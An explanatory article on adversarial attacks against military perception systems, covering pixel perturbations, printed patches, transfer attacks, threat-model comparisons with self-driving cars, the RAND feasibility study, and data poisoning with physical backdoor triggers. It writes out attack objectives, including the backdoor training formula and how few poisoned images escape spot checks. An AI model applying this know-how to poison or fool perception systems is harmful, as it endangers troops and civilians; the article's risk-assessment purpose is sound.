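# Adversarial Attacks on Military Machine Perception: How to Judge Which Threats Are Realistic

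## What an adversarial attack on military perception is

A military perception system uses sensors and trained models to detect, identify and track objects. Armed forces use these systems on surveillance aircraft, drones and ground vehicles. Most of the models are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers, called weights, that are learned from labelled examples rather than set by a programmer. An adversarial attack is a change to a model's input or training that is designed to make the model err. An enemy might use one to stop a detector from flagging a column of trucks to an analyst, or to make it report a shed as a missile launcher.

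Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, but they define the term differently. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define it broadly as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the narrower and more common definition, which requires the input to look natural and differ only slightly from a real example. A painted panel the size of a door meets only the broad definition. That definition suits military use better, because a truck crew is free to change how its vehicle looks. Taken literally, though, it would also cover netting, smoke and dummy tanks. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from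 the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, classify such methods separately as "nonadversarial". This distinction is useful because an enemy can hang up a net without knowing anything about the model.

Models also fail without an enemy's involvement when inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Robustness to such inputs does not reliably come with robustness to attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked detectors on aerial images. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, came first on clean images and on images with added fog, rain or snow, but was not in the top five against two of the four computed attacks.

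Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, trace the idea of adversarial attacks back to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. The modern field began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed the pixels of photographs so slightly that people could hardly notice, and a leading image network labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich". Printed attacks followed, including patterned spectacle frames against face recognition and stickers on stop signs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker that could make a network report a toaster from anywhere in a scene. These experiments showed that the effect exists, but they are poor evidence about the detectors that armies buy today.

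### The path of one image

When a surveillance aircraft films a truck on a road, sunlight reflects off the truck, crosses several kilometres of air and reaches the sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. Software corrects and compresses the grid, and a radio link may carry it to a ground station. A detector, the network that finds objects, then returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Next, a tracker matches boxes between frames, so that the truck in frames 40 and 41 counts as one truck. Many trackers can keep following an object through a few frames where the detector finds nothing. If there are several sensors, sensor fusion combines their readings into one judgement. Finally, a person or a machine acts on the result.

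Zhang and colleagues based their study on a chain of this kind. The US side, "Blue", searches for a valuable enemy asset with a camera, a synthetic aperture radar (a radar that forms an image as its platform moves) and receivers that pick up the asset's emissions. Models run on each feed, a fusion system weighs the detections, and people review the positive ones. A reviewer may therefore throw out a false positive (an object reported where there is none) that an attacker causes, but nobody reviews a false negative (an object missed).

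When an attack drone guides itself over the last stretch of its flight, the detector and tracker feed the steering directly, within seconds, and there may be no person to check the detections. An unmanned ground vehicle uses its detections to choose a path and perhaps to warn a remote operator. It also passes close to the objects it has to recognise, at ground level, where an enemy can prepare the scene.

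An attacker can intervene at several points along the path, and also before it begins:

| Point in the chain | What normally happens there | What an attacker could change | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the weights to labelled images | The images, the labels or the weights | Digital |
| Scene | The object stands in its surroundings | Paint, printed patterns, nearby objects | Physical |
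| Signal | Light or radio waves travel to the sensor | The signal before it arrives | Physical |
| Image data | Software processes and transmits the image | Pixel values | Digital |
| Detector, tracker, fusion | Software turns the image into a judgement | Code or weights | Digital |

Mei and colleagues define physical attacks as those on the object or the imaging process, and digital attacks as those on the pixel values after the camera has captured them. Digital attacks require access to the system's data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy already inside Blue's network could do more destructive things than change pixels. They therefore assume an attacker who works in the physical scene.

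### Scores, gradients and the allowed set

Image classification assigns the single object in a picture to a category. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines object detection as classifying and locating all the objects in a picture. A typical detector computes scores for many candidate boxes of various sizes and positions. The scores measure how strongly the pixels in a box resemble a truck, a person or any other kind of object in the training data. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold and merges those that overlap. A lower threshold misses fewer objects but produces more false alarms.

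Vassilev and colleagues explain that hiding an object from a detector is harder than changing the label a classifier gives it, because the attacker has to succeed in many boxes of different scales at once. Suppose a truck scores 0.9 in one box and 0.8 in a slightly larger one, and the detection threshold is 0.5. An attack that lowers only the first score to 0.3 fails because the detector still finds the truck in the second box. Raising one box's score above the threshold can be enough to create a false object, though a tracker may need to detect it again in the next frames.

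To move these scores on purpose, an attacker can use the same mathematics that trains the network. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, from near zero for a confident correct answer to large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Training software repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel were slightly brighter. The attacker then adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

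Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem in the form that most of the field now uses:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* the correct answer, *θ* the weights, *L* the loss and *δ* the change. The attacker looks for the change in the set *S* that makes the loss as large as possible. That set, in their words, "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". It is a mathematical statement of the part of the threat model that covers what the attacker can do. What the attacker knows determines whether it can solve the problem directly or has to approximate.

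In most early work, *S* contained every image in which no pixel had changed by more than a small amount *ε*. The quickest attack takes a single step, *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*), which changes each pixel by the full *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and returns the image to *S* whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ended at very similar losses every time. They conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients would not do much better.

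One explanation for why tiny changes have such an effect is that they add up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists this among several explanations without choosing between them. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, shifting every pixel by *ε* in the unfavourable direction moves the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can be large with a million pixels. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels. Szegedy and colleagues showed the difference on handwritten digits. About half the digits were still classified correctly under random noise that left them hardly readable to people, while a computed change roughly a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero.

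A patch calls for a different *S*. The attacker may choose any colours, but only within the patch, and cannot know in advance exactly how the camera will frame it. Brown and colleagues therefore optimised one pattern for its average effect:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

The operator *A* applies a transformation *t*, such as rotation or resizing, to patch *p* and inserts it into image *x* at location *l*. The label the attacker wants is *ŷ*. The average covers many images, locations and transformations. This is the same kind of search as before, but the attacker is allowed to make different changes to the image.

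The list matters because a defence's guarantee covers only the changes in *S*. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that kept 46% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs against their strongest attack. That figure applies to small changes spread over the image, not to a bright sticker. Gilmer and colleagues argued that the rules used throughout the literature on such defences did not correspond to any specific security concern. They set out a range of alternatives, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to letting the attacker submit any input, and asked researchers to name a real situation in which their chosen rule would apply.

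### When the attacker acts, and to what end

*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of what a threat model specifies: whether the attacker can influence the training data, whether it has the model's parameters, and whether it needs a particular wrong output or any wrong output will do.

An evasion attack targets a finished model in use. The formula above describes this kind of attack, since *θ* stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the weights, while the model is still learning. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general, but a backdoor lets it behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be a physical object, as Drenkow and colleagues demonstrated on a common object detector. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only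 attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. An enemy therefore needs a way into the supply chain and, months or years afterwards, a way to put the trigger in front of the sensor.

An attack's purpose can vary independently of its timing. Zhang and colleagues divide Red's options into stealth, which aims at false negatives, and deception, which uses decoys to produce false positives and so wear out Blue's reviewers, "at least until Blue is forced to ignore the AI system". They studied only stealth, so their finding that such attacks pose less risk than academic work implies should not be applied to decoys. A third aim is to make the detector find an object but mislabel it, so that a launcher is logged as a lorry, for example.

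### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a very strong assumption that analysts make mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Not everyone uses the labels this way. Guesmi and colleagues use "grey-box" for any attack that transfers from one model to another.

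An attacker who can neither see nor query a model has to rely on this carrying-over, or transfer. The attacker trains a proxy model, computes the attack there with full knowledge of the proxy, and hopes that the enemy's model shares the weakness. Szegedy and colleagues reported that a "relatively large fraction" of their examples transferred, but the fraction varied widely. Changes computed for one small network made it misclassify every digit, but made a slightly larger network misclassify only 6.6%. In the other direction the figure was 20.3%, and between two simple linear models it reached 87.1%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either of the two networks, so the transfer was no accident. These were roughly the smallest changes that defeated the first model, and larger ones might transfer better. Still, the success rate on a proxy is by itself weak evidence of the rate on the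 target.

### Where an attack acts and where researchers tested it

"Physical" and "digital" can describe either the attack or the experiment, and researchers often use one word for both. A physical attack changes the scene or the signal before it reaches the sensor, while a digital test uses edited or simulated images. For example, researchers might design a pattern for the roof of a vehicle, paste it into stored aerial photographs and count the vehicles the model misses. They have studied a physical attack, but their evidence is digital because the test leaves out the effects of printing, weather and the camera lens on the pattern.

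*Adversarial Patch* includes both digital and physical tests. Brown and colleagues measured success rates by digitally inserting the patch at random places in 400 test images for each patch size. They also printed the patch and laid it on a table beside a banana, and the network's answer changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. This physical test was very small, and they had used the model's weights to design the patch. When they tried the printed patch on someone else's phone application, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture, a limitation that the graph of success rates does not show. They suggested that they had not optimised the pattern for printing, which may explain the weaker result.

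An attack that uses a visible patch can also be digital. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers, contrasts Brown's sticker with LaVAN, a method from the same period whose equally visible patch of noise was meant for the digital domain. In their survey of 94 attacks, Guesmi and colleagues record physical-world testing as a separate property, alongside the attacker's goal and knowledge.

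The RAND study needs to be read with the same care. Zhang and colleagues assume an enemy who can only alter the scene, but they acknowledge that many of their experiments rely on digital delivery and white-box knowledge, which they call a best case for Red. An attack that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work in the field, but success does not establish whether it would work on a real vehicle seen from a real aircraft.

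## How a military threat model differs from a civilian one

Much of the research on attacks against machine perception is written with self-driving cars in mind. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers on defences in 2018 and found that perhaps the most common example was a stop sign altered slightly so that cars misread it. A military analyst has to work out which of this literature's assumptions hold in a war, and published success rates are not enough to decide that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns that a success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates for different threat models or attacker goals are not directly comparable.

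Civilian and military threat models have the same parts. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assumes that the attacker of a civilian car has physical access to nearby objects and exposed sensors, remote access to signals and data, or privileged access to the software and the stored model, depending on the attack. An army could sort attackers by the same kinds of access, but who has each kind and what they would do with it would differ.

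| Question | Self-driving car | Military system |
|---|---|---|
| Does an attacker surely exist? | No; most journeys involve none | Yes in wartime, though not in every image |
| What resources does it have? | Usually those of one person or a small group | Up to those of a state |
| Who owns the altered object? | Usually someone else, such as the owner of a road sign | Often the attacker, who can repaint its own trucks |
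| Must the change escape human notice? | It helps, because someone may repair the sign | Seldom, unless a person checks the image |
| Can the attacker buy and probe the model? | It can buy the car, but may struggle to query the model | Rarely by purchase; capture, theft or a public model may serve |
| How fast does each side adapt? | The maker updates its software; few opponents respond | Each side answers the other, within days or weeks of noticing a change |
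| Whom does an error harm? | Passengers and other people on the road | Troops who miss a threat, or civilians whom a system takes for a target |

### The differences in turn

Unlike a carmaker planning for ordinary journeys, an army at war cannot assume that most of its missions will involve no attacker. NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, in an article on adversarial machine learning, argues that defence systems will always operate where the other side has the time and ability to build adversarial attacks. It adds that armies most want to use robots in enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

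The attacker's presence matters because a hardened model often makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of the 2018 paper, wrote there that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose hardening costs *c* points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *g* points on attacked ones. It pays only if the share *q* of attacked images is large enough:

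$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If a hardened model scores 4 points lower without an attack and 40 points higher under attack, it is worth using only if attackers are present at least about 9% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which the threshold for one hardened model was 7.1%, counting only attackers of the assumed kind.

In war there is certainly an enemy, but that doesn't make *q* large. Most frames from a surveillance aircraft show nothing of interest, and the enemy may prefer camouflage nets to computed patterns. But the enemy will spend its effort on the objects it most wants to protect. If missing one of those objects matters ten times as much as an ordinary error, the gain in the example is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to about 1%.

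A state can also prepare more thoroughly than a vandal can. *Hacking AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, advises developers in national security to expect adversaries who are skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Money and staff help most with the physical side of an attack. An army can paint its own truck, film it from its own aircraft and try again. However, it cannot test the paint against the enemy's model without a copy of that model, and an irregular force may also lack the aircraft.

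An army's clearest advantage over a saboteur is that it owns the object it alters. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, assumes that the attacker can place reflectors on the target and the ground around it, and has time to work out where to put them. This is plausible for an army hiding its own vehicle. It is also plausible that the attacker does not know the angle from which the radar will view the target, as the study assumes. The study initially assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the recognition model, which is much less plausible, but relaxes this assumption in a later test.

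A civilian attacker can own the altered object too. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives its own car in front of the victim's and shows patterns on a rear-mounted screen. The attacker therefore needs no access to road signs and can change the pattern while driving.

Whether a change must escape human notice depends on who might see it and what they could do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with a completely undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can make an attack last longer, since a road crew will eventually replace a defaced sign, but an attacker who cannot be subtle may still succeed with an obvious change. An army truck has even more freedom, because it can take any appearance that still lets it drive and carry its load, much like the malicious software in their examples, which can take any form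 that still runs.

Conspicuous paint can still be a mistake, even if analysts look only at what the detector flags. They will never see the truck if the pattern hides it from the detector in every frame, but if the pattern fails in some frames, the detector may lead an analyst to a truck with a strange panel on its roof.

Attackers' access to the model differs less between military and civilian settings than the secrecy of military equipment suggests. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) point out in *Crash Course* that an attacker would need to own a car's recognition model to query it. Anyone with enough money can take a first step by buying the car. An enemy's surveillance aircraft isn't for sale, but it can be captured. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, a textbook chapter on unmanned aircraft, recounts how Iran captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and put it on display.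 Capturing an aircraft does not by itself provide a working copy of its software. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes another route, in which a hostile machine that already has access to a military network sends the model many queries and builds a copy from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The advantage went to whoever recognised a failure and replaced the equipment fastest. They estimate that a force would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to send out new software and weeks to train people. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, which depends partly on luck and on how often someone makes spot checks.

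They also argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because developers can easily train the model on that example. CSET is more pessimistic, arguing that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning the way they patch ordinary software. Both positions can be true, because retraining can remove one pattern's effect while leaving the weakness that made the pattern possible.

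Gilmer and colleagues explain that the outcome between attacker and defender depends on who moves first. If the enemy settles on a method that does not depend on the defender's current model, the defender can collect examples and train on them, but if the enemy can compute a new pattern against each new model, the defender has no fixed set of examples to train on. Repainting a vehicle fleet is slow, which favours the defender as long as it can keep the enemy from learning about the updated model.

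The last difference is who is harmed when the system fails. When a car's detector fails, the victims are its passengers or people nearby. A military false negative usually harms the side that owns the system, as when a convoy drives into an ambush its sensors missed. A false positive can kill civilians unconnected to either side. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so anyone writing a military threat model has to specify which error the attacker wants and whom it would harm.

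### Where the contrast fails

The comparison assumes that a military system contains a secret military model, and many may not. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) warns that poorly supported groups may adapt commercial or academic models as a cheap way to gain military capability. Its example is a terrorist organisation that turns a face recognition model into a targeting system for exploding drones. The paper presents this as a danger to prepare for and reports no actual case. The same reasoning applies to a regular army that loads a publicly available detector onto commercial drones.

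An army that uses a publicly available detector gives its enemy much of what a white-box attacker needs. The enemy can download the same detector and compute an attack at leisure. If the army has trained the detector further on its own images, the weights will differ and the enemy must hope that the attack transfers, though it still has a much better starting point than a blind guess. Civilian and military systems also have common origins more generally. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, observe that many kinds of autonomous systems have adopted general-purpose vision models and inherited the weaknesses researchers had already found in them.

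An army can also start with attack methods published in civilian research. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) covers camouflage patterns that researchers computed to hide vehicles from detectors, and notes that this work has a large impact on military applications.

The contrast also fails for some civilian systems, which face attackers every day. Spam filters and malware detectors have had motivated opponents for decades, and Gilmer and colleagues present research on them as a model of realism. A military ground vehicle that moves supplies around a guarded depot in peacetime may face fewer attackers than a taxi. The analyst should fill in the table for the particular system and mission rather than rely on the label "military".

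### Two meanings of a strict security requirement

People often say that military systems have strict security requirements, but they mean two different things by this. As a result, some conclude that attacks on the data inside the system are unrealistic, while others conclude that the system must withstand them.

In one sense, the requirement is to keep attackers away from the model and its data, using encrypted links, guarded networks, vetted suppliers and locked hardware. Good protection makes a digital attack less likely but does little against a physical one. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, writing for the car supplier Bosch, note that an attacker can change a vehicle's surroundings instead of hacking into the vehicle, which makes such attacks much easier to carry out on a large scale.

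In the other sense, the requirement is that the system must fail very rarely even when someone is trying to make it fail. Protecting the system from intrusion helps but may not be enough. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of an intrusion during a campaign at 1 in 1,000, and an intruder could blind the detector nine times out of ten. The chance of that failure is then 9 in 10,000. If the requirement allows only 1 in 10,000, the developer cannot leave the attack out of the tests on the grounds that it is unlikely. The developer has to improve the protection, harden the model or show that the mission can still succeed with a blinded detector.

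Average accuracy cannot demonstrate reliability of this kind. Willers and colleagues criticise common measures for counting every miss equally. A car travelling at 30 km/h is in little danger of hitting a pedestrian it overlooks 500 metres away, yet that miss counts as much as overlooking a person directly in front. An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing when the errors happen. A commander can usually accept a detector that misses one truck in 10,000 at random. A detector that misses every truck carrying a certain panel may have the same average accuracy on old test images, but it will fail once the enemy starts printing those panels.

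This is why anyone who calls an attack "unrealistic" should say for what purpose. A planner allocating a limited budget may set aside an unlikely intrusion that an engineer certifying a weapon may have to test for.

### The charge that academic threat models are contrived

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They called such setups "toy games" and asked, for each supposed application, whether an attacker with that goal would choose to follow these rules.

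They did not think so in the case of the stop sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Carmakers have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can similarly use a plate cover or fake mud, for example, which work even when a person reviews the photograph.

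Gilmer and colleagues described an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since none had an error rate of zero. Many of the defences raised the ordinary error rate, which made this attack easier. They concluded that anyone who lowers a system's ordinary accuracy should assume it has become less secure.

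Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them at will and expect them in other models. An error that nobody could have predicted is of little use to an enemy. His objection is strong in the military case, where an enemy has to commit paint and crews before it knows the result.

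The criticism rules out one kind of attacker, who edits pixels invisibly and has no better option. It leaves open what an army might do with paint on its own vehicles, so it does not show that armies can ignore adversarial attacks. The stop sign argument also changes when the attacker needs the object intact. A saboteur can knock over the sign, but an army hiding a launcher still needs to be able to fire it, so its simple alternatives to an adversarial attack are to cover the launcher with a net or put it in a barn.

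Marchiori and colleagues made a similar assessment of attacks on autonomous vehicles six years later. They examined 14 published attacks and recorded which of four things each one required:

- access to the model's parameters;
- access to its output, so that the attacker can query it;
- direct control of its input, after the camera;
- placement of a physical object in the scene.

They judged the first three hard to obtain in practice. Physical placement seemed more realistic to them, but the attacker still has to know which road the car will take, and changing weather and traffic may spoil the effect. Their realistic attacker therefore has limited access to the model's design, little knowledge of the training data and no easy way to tamper with sensor readings.

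The list is useful in war because some of the four requirements become harder to meet and one becomes easier. Parameters and output are usually harder to get than in civilian settings, unless the model is public. Direct input requires breaking into a defended network. Physical placement is easier because the attacker owns the truck, although the attacker doesn't know when or from where an aircraft will image it.

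Marchiori and colleagues present their paper as work in progress, based on judgement and a reading of the literature rather than new experiments. They left out poisoning attacks because they expect that carmakers will have to produce and check their own training data. A military developer who starts from a public model cannot make that assumption.

### RAND's scenario, questions and finding

The RAND study of December 2022 is the most direct attempt to apply this scepticism to the armed forces. In its near-future scenario, Blue searches for a valuable Red asset. People can examine only a small part of the incoming intelligence, so Blue relies on models to sift it, and Red knows this. The researchers assume the asset is visible to at least one of Blue's three types of sensor.

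For a given system, Zhang and colleagues advise the US Department of Defense to consider how the system supports the mission and how well it needs to perform. They then set out four questions:

1. Does Red want to interfere with this mission or system?
2. What can Red plausibly do to influence the model's output?
3. What would it cost Red?
4. What could Blue do about it, for example by retraining the model, and at what cost?

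The questions give the enemy's goals and budget the same weight as the model's weaknesses. A laboratory success rate is only part of the answer to question 2.

Their main finding is that hiding attacks pose less risk to the department than academic research implies, because such attacks require extensive knowledge, many of the ways to deliver them are impractical, and ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. They supported this with computer experiments and drone flights over a Jeep carrying printed patches. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks, which led them to suspect that researchers had picked their best examples.

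This finding means that the risk is smaller than its reputation suggests, not that it is zero. Its scope is also narrow. The researchers left out decoys because they lacked time and resources and because their sponsor preferred it. They tried only a few of the many combinations of model and attack, and used open speech recordings to keep the work unclassified. Even within these limits the results varied, and they thought attacks on systems that recognise speakers and transcribe speech might be approaching operational relevance. The evidence is also almost four years old, and the researchers themselves expected new methods to keep appearing.

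### Three cases

RAND's scenario concerns surveillance. Military perception does other jobs as well, and three cases cover enough of them to show how the answers change.

A surveillance aircraft flies many kilometres from the area it watches. Analysts have minutes or hours to review its detections, and can often point another sensor at the same place. The enemy wants to hide its vehicles from the detector, but does not know when the aircraft is looking or from what angle. RAND's finding applies most directly to this case.

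An attack drone guides itself over the last stretch of its flight to a target an operator has already chosen, perhaps because jamming has cut its radio link. In an adversarial attack on the drone's perception, the attacker is the vehicle crew trying to fool it. The crew controls the vehicle in view and needs to confuse the drone for only a few seconds. The camera keeps getting closer, so conclusions about patterns seen from a great distance do not apply. The drone may also be a cheap model that runs a publicly available detector.

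An unmanned ground vehicle carries supplies along a track, and a remote operator watches some of the time. The enemy wants the vehicle to stop, leave the track or overlook an obstacle. It does not own the vehicle or, in most cases, the things the vehicle has to recognise, but it may reach the track first. Civilian research is most useful here because this case is the closest to a self-driving car. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that perception in such machines feeds straight into planning and control with little human oversight, so one error can grow as it passes along. Only 19 of the 68 attack papers in their review dealt specifically with autonomous systems, so there is less evidence about whole machines than the volume of research suggests.

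### The easiest complete path

In each case an enemy has several ways to reach its goal. Each way is a path made of steps, and all the steps have to succeed. To fool the surveillance aircraft with a painted roof, for example, the enemy must build a pattern that works on its proxy model, the pattern must transfer to the real detector, it must survive the distance and the weather, and the missed detection must actually keep the truck safe. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that step *j* of path *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance for the whole path is the product of these numbers. An enemy who is free to choose will take the path with the highest product that it can afford:

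$$P_i = \prod_j p_{ij}, \qquad P_{\text{attack}} = \max_i P_i$$

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack helps avoid exaggerating the threat. A pattern that fools its proxy model every time has no effect if the camera cannot resolve it. If the enemy has a 1% chance of getting into the network, a digital attack that works 95% of the time once inside succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts.

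Using the highest success rate among the attack paths, rather than the average, helps an analyst avoid underestimating the threat. Suppose an analyst examines five paths and finds that four would succeed 2% of the time and one 60% of the time. The average is 13.6%, but an enemy that knows which path is best will choose it and succeed about 60% of the time. If the enemy can try all five, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Adding more paths that almost never work to the study would lower the average without making the system safer.

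An enemy's easiest way to disrupt a mission often involves no adversarial attack. For the ground vehicle, it may be a felled tree. Once an enemy has broken into the network, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than computed adversarial attacks, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). An analyst has to include these options, because a developer who hardens the detector and ignores the tree spends money without making the mission safer.

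Neither side knows these probabilities well. The enemy picks the path that looks easiest, which may be the one its engineers already understand. Rough estimates are usually enough to separate a path that nearly works from one that lacks a step. Whenever the defender closes a path, the enemy can turn to the next best, so the analyst has to rank the remaining paths again by what each would now require of the enemy.

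## Whether the attacker can reach the data inside the system

An enemy that knows how to hide a truck by changing a few pixels still has to get those pixels into the system. It can try to change the images as they travel from the sensor to the model, or it can alter the model or its training data. Developers may collect training images years before a mission. Contractors then train and package the model, and maintenance crews install updates. The sensor sends the model live images only in the field. A closed military network protects those live images, but much of the earlier work may take place outside it.

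### Altering images on their way to the model

To change live images, an attacker must control some point between the sensor and the model. When a surveillance aircraft sends its video to a ground station, that point could be the radio link or the ground network. On an attack drone, the camera and the computer sit in the same small airframe, so an attacker would usually have to tamper with the hardware or software before launch.

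Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the video, and authentication keeps an outsider from replacing it. To authenticate the video, the sender computes a short code from each block of data and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards any block whose code does not match. To make the receiver accept a doctored picture, an attacker needs the key or control of a component that holds it. An attacker with neither can still jam the link.

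An attacker who alters live video has to keep up with it. At 25 frames per second, the attacker has an average of 40 milliseconds per frame, and any added delay may show in the timestamps. An investigator can find the altered pixels by comparing the received video with the aircraft's own recording, if there is one. If nobody keeps the original images, little evidence may remain after the mission.

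### Replacing the weights or an update

A trained model is largely a file of numbers. An attacker who can write to that file can make the detector ignore one kind of vehicle wherever it appears, without altering any images. This requires access to the developer's storage, the software that packages updates, the computer maintenance crews use to load them, or the machine that runs the detector. The file can also carry hidden code that runs when a computer loads the model, which is known as a model serialization attack.

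The usual protection is to check that the file has not changed. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for training datasets and model code. A hash is a short number computed from a whole file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the vehicle loads a model only if its hash matches the signed one.

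A signature check catches changes made after the developer signed the file. If an attacker altered the weights earlier, on the developer's machine, the developer will sign the altered model and every vehicle will accept it. The altered file stays on the vehicle, so an investigator can compare it with an older copy and easily find a difference, though it is much harder to work out what a million changed weights do.

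### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning can require the least access of all, because an attacker can do it without entering a military network. If a developer trains on photographs from the internet, an attacker may only need to upload some. A worker at a labelling company can change the labels.

An attacker who only makes the model worse in general will probably be caught out by the developer's accuracy tests. A backdoor avoids this problem. The attacker chooses a trigger *t*, adds it to some training images and gives those images a wrong label *ỹ*. The developer then trains the network as usual, without knowing that the training now solves this problem:

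$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x \in P} L(\theta, x \oplus t, \tilde{y})$$

*D* is the set of untouched images, *P* the set of images the attacker poisoned, and *x* ⊕ *t* an image with the trigger added. As before, *L* is the loss and *θ* the weights. Training lowers both sums at once. Because the trigger appears only in the poisoned images, the network can learn to rely on it when it is present and treat all other images normally. The developer's test images do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score as well on them as a clean one.

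Drenkow and colleagues credit Gu and colleagues with the first known example, in 2019. In one version, a network read handwritten digits correctly unless a small pattern appeared in the image. When the pattern appeared, the network added one to the digit, reading a 3 as a 4.

Developers can look for poisoned images, but a spot check may miss them if there are only a few. If poisoned images make up a fraction *f* of the dataset and someone inspects *n* images at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 500 of 100,000 images are poisoned, someone who inspects 200 has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance falls to about 10%. An inspector who does see one may still take its wrong label for an honest mistake.

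Records of each image's source are more useful once someone suspects an attack, because the developer can remove all images from the suspect source and retrain the model. A developer who has downloaded only the trained weights has no images to inspect.

### A backdoor with a printed trigger

Most academic work on backdoors has used triggers that researchers add to image files. Drenkow and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), instead used a physical trigger, a bull's-eye pattern. The detector reported a teddy bear when the bull's-eye appeared with a person, but its answer stayed correct when the pattern was absent or appeared with any other object. A tester who photographed a bull's-eye on a wall would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

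The enemy plants this attack digitally and sets it off by physically displaying a trigger. Displaying the trigger requires no connection to the system, so an encrypted link and a guarded network give no protection at that point.

A backdoor also avoids some of the difficulties of an ordinary adversarial patch. The poisoned training creates a weakness, so the enemy does not have to find one in the finished model or know its final weights. However, the attack works only if the army adopts the poisoned model, later training does not erase the backdoor, and the sensor captures the trigger clearly.

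Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of getting its images into the dataset, the backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving later training and tests, and the trigger then works on 60% of an aircraft's passes. On average, the trigger works on 3% of passes, but the first two steps succeed or fail once for the whole fleet. There is a 95% chance that the trigger does nothing, and a 5% chance that every aircraft with this model misses a marked vehicle on 60% of its passes. An army that could tolerate a 3% miss rate spread evenly over its missions might not be able to tolerate this risk.

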